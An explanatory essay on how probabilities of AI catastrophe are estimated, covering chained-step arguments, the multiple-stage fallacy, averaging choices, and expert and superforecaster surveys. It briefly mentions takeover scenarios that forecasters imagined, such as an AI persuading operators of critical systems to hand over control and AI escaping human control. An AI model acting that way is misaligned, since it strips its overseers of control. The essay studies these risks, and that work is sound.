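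That is a fair challenge, but the method protects against bad inputs no better than Carlsmith's does. It also multiplies a handful of guesses, and the answer depends on how many there are. Adding a fifth survival story with a 50% chance would halve every result above. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, warns about the error of making an outcome look likely by adding alternative routes to it.

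### Donald Trump's six hurdles

The standard example of a chain gone wrong is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or 1.6%. The last stage was opposition from the party itself. In the part of the article reproduced in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver argued that Republicans would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating Trump.

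By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. At 50% each, the remaining two should have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%, as Yudkowsky pointed out at the time. Trump won the nomination, and Silver conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*).

Silver's mistake was probably to treat the stages too much like separate coin tosses. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing any stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance. His chance of passing the first stage is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, the figure Silver used. But his chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 11%, seven times the chance of winning six coin tosses. A weak candidate would rarely pass four stages, so after Trump passed four, the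 probability that he was strong would have risen to 86%. On these invented numbers, his chance of passing the last two stages was then 72%, close to the markets' estimate.

Trump still starts as an outsider in this example, at 11%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* similarly says in Silver's defence that a low figure in August 2015 may have been reasonable. It suggests the more likely error was to think that if Trump got through four stages, he would still have only an even chance at each remaining one.

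Steps towards an AI catastrophe can share a hidden cause in the same way. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent, in which case each of the four survival stories has an 80% chance, or incompetent, in which case each has a 20% chance. Before anything has happened, each story has a 50% chance. The chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 21%, rather than the 6.25% given by multiplying four 50% chances. Both Carlsmith and Cappelen and colleagues ask for conditional probabilities, which would account for the shared cause if people could supply them. But it is hard to imagine how much one's view of the world would have changed by the time the early steps had come true.

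### Does splitting an argument make disaster look unlikely?

Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy, and he thinks nobody should reason this way. People forget to condition on the earlier stages, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and prefer middling probabilities. In March 2016, for example, Trump must have had something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning at the convention. Without a prediction market to support them, such numbers sound overconfident, especially to readers who have learned to distrust their own certainty. A forecaster who should say 90% at each of six steps, but says 75% to be safe, ends up with 18% instead of 53%. A sceptic can lower the figure further by adding steps.

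Errors compound even when the estimates are unbiased. If each of six estimates is off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, some will cancel and the product will typically be off by a factor of about 2.7. If all the errors are in the same direction, the product will be off by a factor of about 11.

Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will tend towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the form of the argument. As a counterexample, he made up a chain in which survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Estimates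 that seem modest at every step can therefore produce a low probability of either doom or survival, depending on which outcome the chain is built to reach.

Carlsmith answered that some claims really are conjunctions. If somebody predicts that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, it is right to count each coincidence against the prediction. He thought the argument for AI catastrophe had at least two or three separate parts however it was described, since people have to build the AI and then fail to control it. He also noted that humanity might survive with only two of the three conditions in the survival chain, which is a weakness of that chain. To deal with correlation between steps, he suggested finding the hidden cause and making it a separate step. In Silver's case, that would mean first estimating how likely it was that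 Trump was a very good campaigner.

Another well-known error goes in the opposite direction. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion and a break can't be more likely than a break alone. Vivid details make a story seem more likely when they should make it seem less likely, and breaking the story into steps is the obvious cure. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, a veteran of Tetlock's forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate that cryonics would work Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious case,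 asked to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

Judging by the reviews of Carlsmith's report, splitting the argument into more steps does seem to lower the answer, but by far too little to explain why Soares and the superforecasters were so far apart. When Soares went from three steps to six, his answer fell from 77% to 69%, even though he was wary of this effect. The superforecasters' median answers for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% for the chain as a whole. Part of that gap may arise because the product of the medians need not equal the median of everyone's products. Carlsmith's own three-step version, 65% × 35% × 20%, came to the same 5% as his six-step version, although he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

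### One writer, two answers

The figure a chain produces is rarely the final one, because its maker then decides how much to trust it. In June 2025 a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum published a final figure of 2.76% for AI dooming humanity by 2040. The blogger started with Liron Shapira's list of eleven reasons someone might give for not expecting doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon (which the blogger gave 15%) or that researchers can solve the alignment of superintelligence (20%). These combined to a 30.63% chance of doom.

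The blogger then multiplied the result by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had always been wrong, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave very low figures, and by 0.6 because AI developers and top officials did not act as if they were afraid. Together these adjustments cut the estimate by a factor of about eleven.

A year later the same blogger published an estimate of 17.42%. The list of reasons now gave 42.22%, but the blogger had dropped two of the three adjustments, having decided that the record of failed prophecies proved little, since nobody would be around to remember a correct one, and that it had been naive to be reassured by the behaviour of developers and officials. The remaining adjustment, for the superforecasters, was now a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their estimate of 0.88% and 40% on the blogger's 42.22%.

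Under the old adjustments, 42.22% would have become 3.8%. As the blogger acknowledged, the large jump therefore came almost entirely from a change of mind about how far to defer to other people, rather than from a year of news about AI.

The old adjustments were also applied incorrectly. The blogger called them Bayes factors but multiplied the probability by them instead of the *odds*. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. At a starting probability of 30.63%, the error is minor, since the correct answer would have been 3.8%. But as one commenter observed, the blogger's method could never have produced a result above 9%, whatever the list of reasons implied. A person who began 99% sure of doom would have ended at 8.9%, whereas applying the same factors to the odds gives 90%.

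The new method involves a similar choice that is easy to miss. If the blogger had kept the 60% weight but averaged the logarithms of the odds, the answer would have been 4.9% instead of 17.42%.

### Which average does a decision need?

The same choice of average determines the headline figure in *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay written for a prize competition. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, had offered the prize to anyone who could change its mind about the probabilities of AI catastrophe. The essay collected many people's estimates for the steps of a chain like Carlsmith's, then repeatedly drew one estimate for each step and multiplied them. About a third of the resulting artificial forecasts were below 1%, and 7.6% were above 35%. The essay summarised them with their geometric mean, 1.6%. Their ordinary arithmetic mean is 9.65%, roughly what the fund already believed about the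 risk by 2100.

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Suppose 0.1% and 20% are equally credible values for the risk. Their arithmetic mean is about 10%, and their geometric mean is 1.4%. The essay averaged odds rather than probabilities, which here gives 1.6%. The geometric mean is much lower than the arithmetic mean because it gives a tenfold difference between two small numbers the same weight as a tenfold difference between two large ones.

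A government choosing whether to act on this uncertainty needs the arithmetic mean. If 1,000 planets each face a risk of 0.1% and another 1,000 each face a risk of 20%, about one planet in the first group and 200 in the second will be destroyed. A government that can't tell which group its planet is in therefore faces a risk of 201 in 2,000, or about 10%. If it plans for the geometric mean, 1.4%, it is preparing for about 28 destroyed planets instead of 201.

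A commenter on the essay made the same argument with a bet. If the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the overall chance is 25%. A bet that wins $80 or loses $20 then earns $5 on average. Someone who took the geometric mean of the odds would put the chance at about 9% and turn the bet down.

The geometric mean is easier to justify when the two figures come from two people. If one capable forecaster says 0.1% and another says 20%, they are judging the same planet, not describing two types of planet, and there are theoretical and practical reasons for combining forecasts by averaging the logarithms of their odds. The essay's data were people's opinions, so its author had some grounds for using the geometric mean. But the author also presented the spread as a range of worlds we might be living in, and a risk spread over possible worlds calls for the arithmetic mean. One commenter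 proposed first pooling people's opinions about each step geometrically, then averaging arithmetically over the remaining uncertainty and betting on the result.

Drawing each step's probability separately creates another problem, because it can combine one expert's answer for one step with another expert's answer for the next. Suppose one expert gives 10% to each of two steps and another gives 90% to each. Their totals are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random adds two forecasts of 9% that neither expert would accept, and the average falls to 25%.

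The author cared more about the spread than the 1.6%, and complained that a single average can be as useless as knowing, when buying trousers, that people have an average of 1.97 legs. This is right if a government can find out which situation it is in before it has to act, because it could then ban a dangerous technology and permit a safe one. If it has to decide without knowing, the spread doesn't change the expected number of deaths, and 10% is the figure to use.

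### What if the argument is wrong?

Every calculation so far takes its own list of steps for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied what happens when one doesn't. Their main case was the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, which physicists had answered with extremely small probabilities. Ord and colleagues pointed out that such a number is only the probability of disaster if the physicists' argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

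P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

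A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is wrong is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical research papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. A paper can also be wrong and never be retracted. The flaw may be in the background theory, the model built on it or the arithmetic.

An argument about what unbuilt machines will do decades from now is surely fragile, and an estimate based on one should allow for the argument being wrong. If there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's six steps are the wrong way to think about the problem, and a 15% chance of catastrophe in that case, his 5% becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. That is a modest change to a number he was already unsure of. The 15% is a guess, and using 2% instead would give 4.4%. The same adjustment changes extreme figures much more. Someone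 who gives each of the four survival stories a 90% chance, and so puts the risk at 0.01%, should raise it to about 3%, or to about 0.4% with the 2% guess. Yampolskiy's 99.999999% falls to about 83% with the 15% guess.

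## What have surveys and forecasting tournaments found?

Few people who state a probability of AI catastrophe have calculated it by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps. Officials and journalists more often quote the median answer from some group. These medians range from less than 1% to 70%, and much of that range comes from differences in the question and in who chose to answer.

### The estimates of 2026

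Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In its ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive (over 800 million at today's population) die within five years.

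The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts for different rates of AI progress. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The figures were 1% and 5% by 2050, and 0.08% and 1% by 2030.

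As with Amodei's good and bad paths, the overall risk depends on how likely each future is. The risk by 2100 is 4% if rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance, and 8% if those chances are reversed. Either figure could be higher or lower than the same experts' p(doom), because the definition of catastrophe used here includes an AI-caused war that kills a billion people, even if humanity recovers, but excludes a permanent AI takeover without mass deaths.

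The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters gave the highest estimate, although they are often cited as sceptics about AI risk.

A tenth survey, on the benefits of AI, followed in June and July. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects Americans' life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The estimated risk of catastrophe is also five times as high under rapid progress.

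Another 2026 study produced much higher figures, but for a less severe event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers, here over three rounds. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of causing a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030. They gave the highest average, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities. Their average for that risk was 12% if governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

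But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. By the conversion Carlsmith used, Hurricane Katrina would have met the cost threshold. This low threshold probably explains most of the gap between this study and LEAP, whose experts gave between 0.08% and 1% for a catastrophe by 2030. A headline saying that experts see a one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe within five years would use the survey's term correctly, but most readers would imagine something much worse.

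### What AI researchers answered in 2023

Researchers have collected opinions on AI risk for over a decade. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity, a category that includes many outcomes short of catastrophe.

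The best-known figures come from a much larger survey in autumn 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted. All had recently published in one of six leading conferences and journals. They were asked about extinction in several ways. In the table, "catastrophe" means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

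| What the researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause a catastrophe | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes a catastrophe | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause a catastrophe within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the long-run effect is extremely bad, for example extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

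The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the first question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A newspaper can therefore truthfully report that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, using the median, or at 16%, using the mean. Someone who thought each respondent equally likely to be right would need the mean, for the same reason that the government of an unidentified planet did in the last section.

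The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Each researcher saw only one of the three extinction questions, so none of them contradicted themselves, but as a group they made the same mistake as the forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman asked about Poland. The researchers who answered in 2022 also made this mistake, with the same medians of 5% and 10%.

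Answers about timing were even more sensitive to wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating every occupation should take another 69 years.

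Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the estimates of extinction risk hardly changed. That may be reasonable, since two of the three extinction questions had no deadline. It also means that a stable median doesn't show that researchers have stopped learning about AI, or that they revise their extinction estimates when they learn more.

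About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Survey respondents may spend less than a minute on a question about existential risk. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to see what people would forecast if they spent months on such questions, argued with one another and had money at stake. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear war, biological risks and related subjects forecast alone at first, then in teams, over four stages. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to pay prizes, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast and for writing explanations that persuaded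 them.

The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The superforecasters' median for AI killing a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction.

Views varied widely within both groups. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 2.6 percentage points. If 79 of 80 people answered close to zero, a single answer of about 23% would produce a standard deviation that large. Describing the median as "what superforecasters think" leaves out people who gave much higher estimates.

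According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants blamed the format. Teams had to discuss 59 questions through written comments, often under anonymous usernames, and one person recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by then. Another recalled a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey found the first couple of weeks of debate useful but would have preferred to spend the rest on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability.

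Although their medians differed eightfold, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. When asked to divide the time of 100 new researchers, both again gave the most to AI. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks.

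### Why do experts and superforecasters disagree?

Several XPT teams defended low estimates by arguing that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, even for a hostile AI. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and they noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 belong to tribes that have no contact with the outside world. Other forecasters replied that an AI could release an engineered pathogen, or doubted that governments would act in time. McCluskey found that many superforecasters suspected AI was being overhyped, as it had been before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

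In a questionnaire after the tournament, the institute asked participants what they would think if AGI arrived by 2070. The answers come from 78 superforecasters and a little over 20 AI experts, so their starting figures differ slightly from those for all participants.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
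| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2 |

The questions about AGI didn't say that AI had to be the cause, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, the groups' estimates were much closer when they assumed AGI would arrive and looked another century ahead. Much of their disagreement about 2100 seems to have been about timing.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views for a longer discussion, reported in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The "concerned" group, all experts, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of the population or economy, so an AI that seized power but kept the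 economy running would not have counted.

The sceptics' disagreement probably did not come simply from ignorance of the arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, but neither had moved far towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best of these to narrow the 20-point gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point.

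The sceptics and the concerned group agreed far more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would still be difficult for it, and how well society would respond.

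The argument about timing has since faded, at least on LEAP. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In nine months the superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. (XPT forecasters of both kinds had underestimated AI's progress, and superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.)

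Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, proposes a simpler explanation for disagreement among AI specialists: many have never encountered the main ideas of AI safety. Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to share certain intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23).

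The correlation is weak, and differences in familiarity account for only roughly 5% of the variation in the answers (the correlation squared). It also doesn't show that learning the concept makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

A small number of safety researchers could also have produced most of the correlation. They made up 9% of Field's sample and were far less inclined than the others to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics. Answers on familiarity typically varied by 1.3 points. If the safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, the difference between the groups would give a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity made no difference among the other researchers.

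A better test is to show people the arguments and see whether their opinions change. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. However, a short text is a weak intervention, and only 87 people reached the questions after it.

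A live event had more effect. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put common counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that the same 89 people gave before and after it. Their median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

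Hearing the case can therefore change a newcomer's estimate, although some of the audience may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Before the talk, however, people who knew more about the subject did not give reliably higher estimates than those who knew less. Unfamiliarity could explain some low estimates, but this result and the 80-hour sceptics make it a poor explanation for the disagreement as a whole.

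### How much depends on the wording?

For the XPT, the institute also surveyed college graduates. Those asked for a percentage gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction. The institute showed others examples of rare events and asked them for odds of "1 in" some number. Their median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. With eight billion people alive, 2% corresponds to 160 million expected deaths and 1 in 30 million to about 270.

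The graduates probably had no number in mind when asked. They may have thought that extinction was possible but very unlikely, and looked for an answer that sounded small. An answer of 1% or 2% sounds small on a percentage scale, while one in several million sounds small to people who have just read about rare events. This doesn't make the lower figure a better measure of what they believed, since the examples may have pulled it down just as the percentage scale pushed the other one up. The institute changed the format and the examples at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. One reader suggested testing them separately, by showing some people percentages with rare events and others odds with common events such as rolling a five.

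Grace and colleagues think that their respondents' quantitative training may partly protect them from the same mistake. One of the institute's staff, commenting on the tournament's announcement in a personal capacity, said that most of the experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Another reader pointed out that even if changing the format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become 0.003%. Nobody has yet run the experiment on the experts, so we don't know how much of the 3% depends on having asked for a percentage.

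People are also influenced by one another's estimates. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the AI experts ended up at 3%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had treated philosopher Toby Ord's published 10% as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to go above it. Superforecasters had the same list and ended up far below nearly every estimate on it, so the list alone can't have determined the answers. Learning from other people's estimates is reasonable, but the resulting figures, like Hinton's adjusted one, are not independent evidence.

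Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the first of the 2023 survey's extinction questions. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Someone who asks several chatbots may therefore see a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

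People reporting survey results sometimes misstate them even when respondents understood the question. In its first LEAP survey, the institute asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explained the error, and the institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

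The two quantities can differ widely. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid anyway, should answer 20% even though they give rapid progress no chance. Anyone who uses the 23% as the chance of rapid progress when combining LEAP's two catastrophe figures repeats the mistake.

### Who answers?

Of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted, 85% didn't take part. That is common in large surveys of experts, but it could skew the results if worried people are more likely to reply. Among respondents, people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. On the extinction question with the lowest result, 41% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If nonrespondents were half as likely to hold that view, the share among everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 41% + 0.85 × 20.5%, or about 24%. If they were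 just as likely, it would still be 41%. It isn't possible to tell from the survey responses alone which figure is closer.

Selection was stronger in the XPT, which required months of work. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The institute warned that its experts did not represent their fields, and an AI researcher with no interest in extinction had little reason to sign up. Field's survey had a response rate of 10%, and most of its safety researchers were recruited through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

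The Harvard audience's median was already about 50% before Soares spoke, ten times the AI researchers' median on a nearly identical question. The wording explains some of the difference, because it told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The respondents were also self-selected. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of the 180 who came are in the matched results. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates who were given the same statement by a student association in 2024.

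## Is there a sound basis for any of the numbers?

Hinton thinks 10% is a reasonable figure but, as Harford notes, has also said that nobody knows how to arrive at a sensible estimate. Axios wrote in September 2026 that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People may take such statements to mean that the probability of something unprecedented has no meaning, or that it has a meaning but nobody has the evidence to say whether it is 0.01%, 10% or 90%. The most careful critics object only to the lack of evidence.

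### Past cases

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the fullest version of that complaint. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by deducing the probability from a theory they both accept, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

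To estimate a driver's risk of an accident, an insurer might look at past accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the group by age or type of car. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. No class is uniquely correct, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can accept. Tetlock believes the method also works for events that look unique. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could treat its exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

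To estimate the probability of extinction by AI, people have used comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasters mainly need to know whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it, and that none of these comparisons helps answer either question.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander shows how much a risk estimate depends on the past events chosen for comparison. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But about a dozen times, an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one, which, in Alexander's telling, then wiped out its predecessor. That suggests a risk of about 100%.

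Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for short records, makes both figures less extreme by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. It gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species. The correction accounts for the small number of cases, but no formula can settle whether a superintelligence is more like an invention such as the tractor or a species such as *Homo erectus*.

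People sometimes choose a reference class without noticing. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an article in Breakthrough Journal, concludes that new risks usually look a lot like old ones. Its two writers base this on their work on environmental predictions of catastrophe, which has taken up much of their careers. Their advice to examine each route to disaster and the assumptions behind it is sound, but what they expect to find comes from treating AI as another environmental scare.

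### Asteroids and terrorist attacks

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In a story Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six plaster busts.

Asteroid impacts are among the few existential risks for which scientists have both data and theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the energy of an impact relates to its frequency, so they can estimate how often much larger ones occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy farming worldwide.

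Nothing similar exists for AI. Several researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming it would need as much as the human brain, then guessing how much computation a brain performs. Even if they guessed correctly, this would help predict when someone might build AGI, but not whether people could control it.

The asteroid calculation works partly because it leaves out what people might do. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that scientists can estimate how often an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs will head for Earth, but can't reliably estimate whether humanity would deflect it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a forecast about AI can't leave human activity out, since without it there would be no AI. Climate scientists can at least ask what would happen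 if nobody tried to cut emissions. It is hard to define "no effort at safety" for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable just to sell them.

Large amounts of data don't guarantee a useful estimate either. Researchers listed more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the number of deaths followed a power law. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor, so the data form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. titotal extended the line to the entire human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of a terrorist attack causing extinction in the next 50 years, but advises readers not to take that number very seriously.

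The data cover attacks whose death tolls differ by a factor of about a thousand, or three tenfold steps. The line has to stay straight for another seven. If it curved down slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower. The slope also changed during those 50 years, as its exponent varied between 1.5 and 3. That difference alone changes the answer by a factor of 10 to the power of 1.5 × 7, or about 30 billion, over seven more tenfold steps.

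The asteroid estimate also extends a trend line beyond most of the data. It deserves more trust because physics gives a reason to expect the trend to continue, and because the danger from asteroids doesn't change with developments like new weapons.

Harford raises the possibility of using smaller, observable losses from AI as evidence about larger ones. titotal doubts that a similar graph of deaths caused by AI would help. There have been too few deaths to establish a trend, and the graph would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But it would describe today's systems, while people who worry about extinction are mostly concerned about systems that don't exist yet.

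### Expert judgement and false modesty

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that relying on judgement only hides the problem, since good judgement also has to draw on some kind of evidence. They examined the XPT, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. After months of discussion, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range.

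The forecasters' written reasons impressed Narayanan and Kapoor even less. Some imagined an AI talking the operators of critical systems into handing over control. Others imagined one that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, or one that looks for resources in space and leaves the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but think anyone could do it as well as the forecasters. In September 2026, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reported a related complaint from Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. He thinks most AI insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields outside AI that they imagine the disaster coming from.

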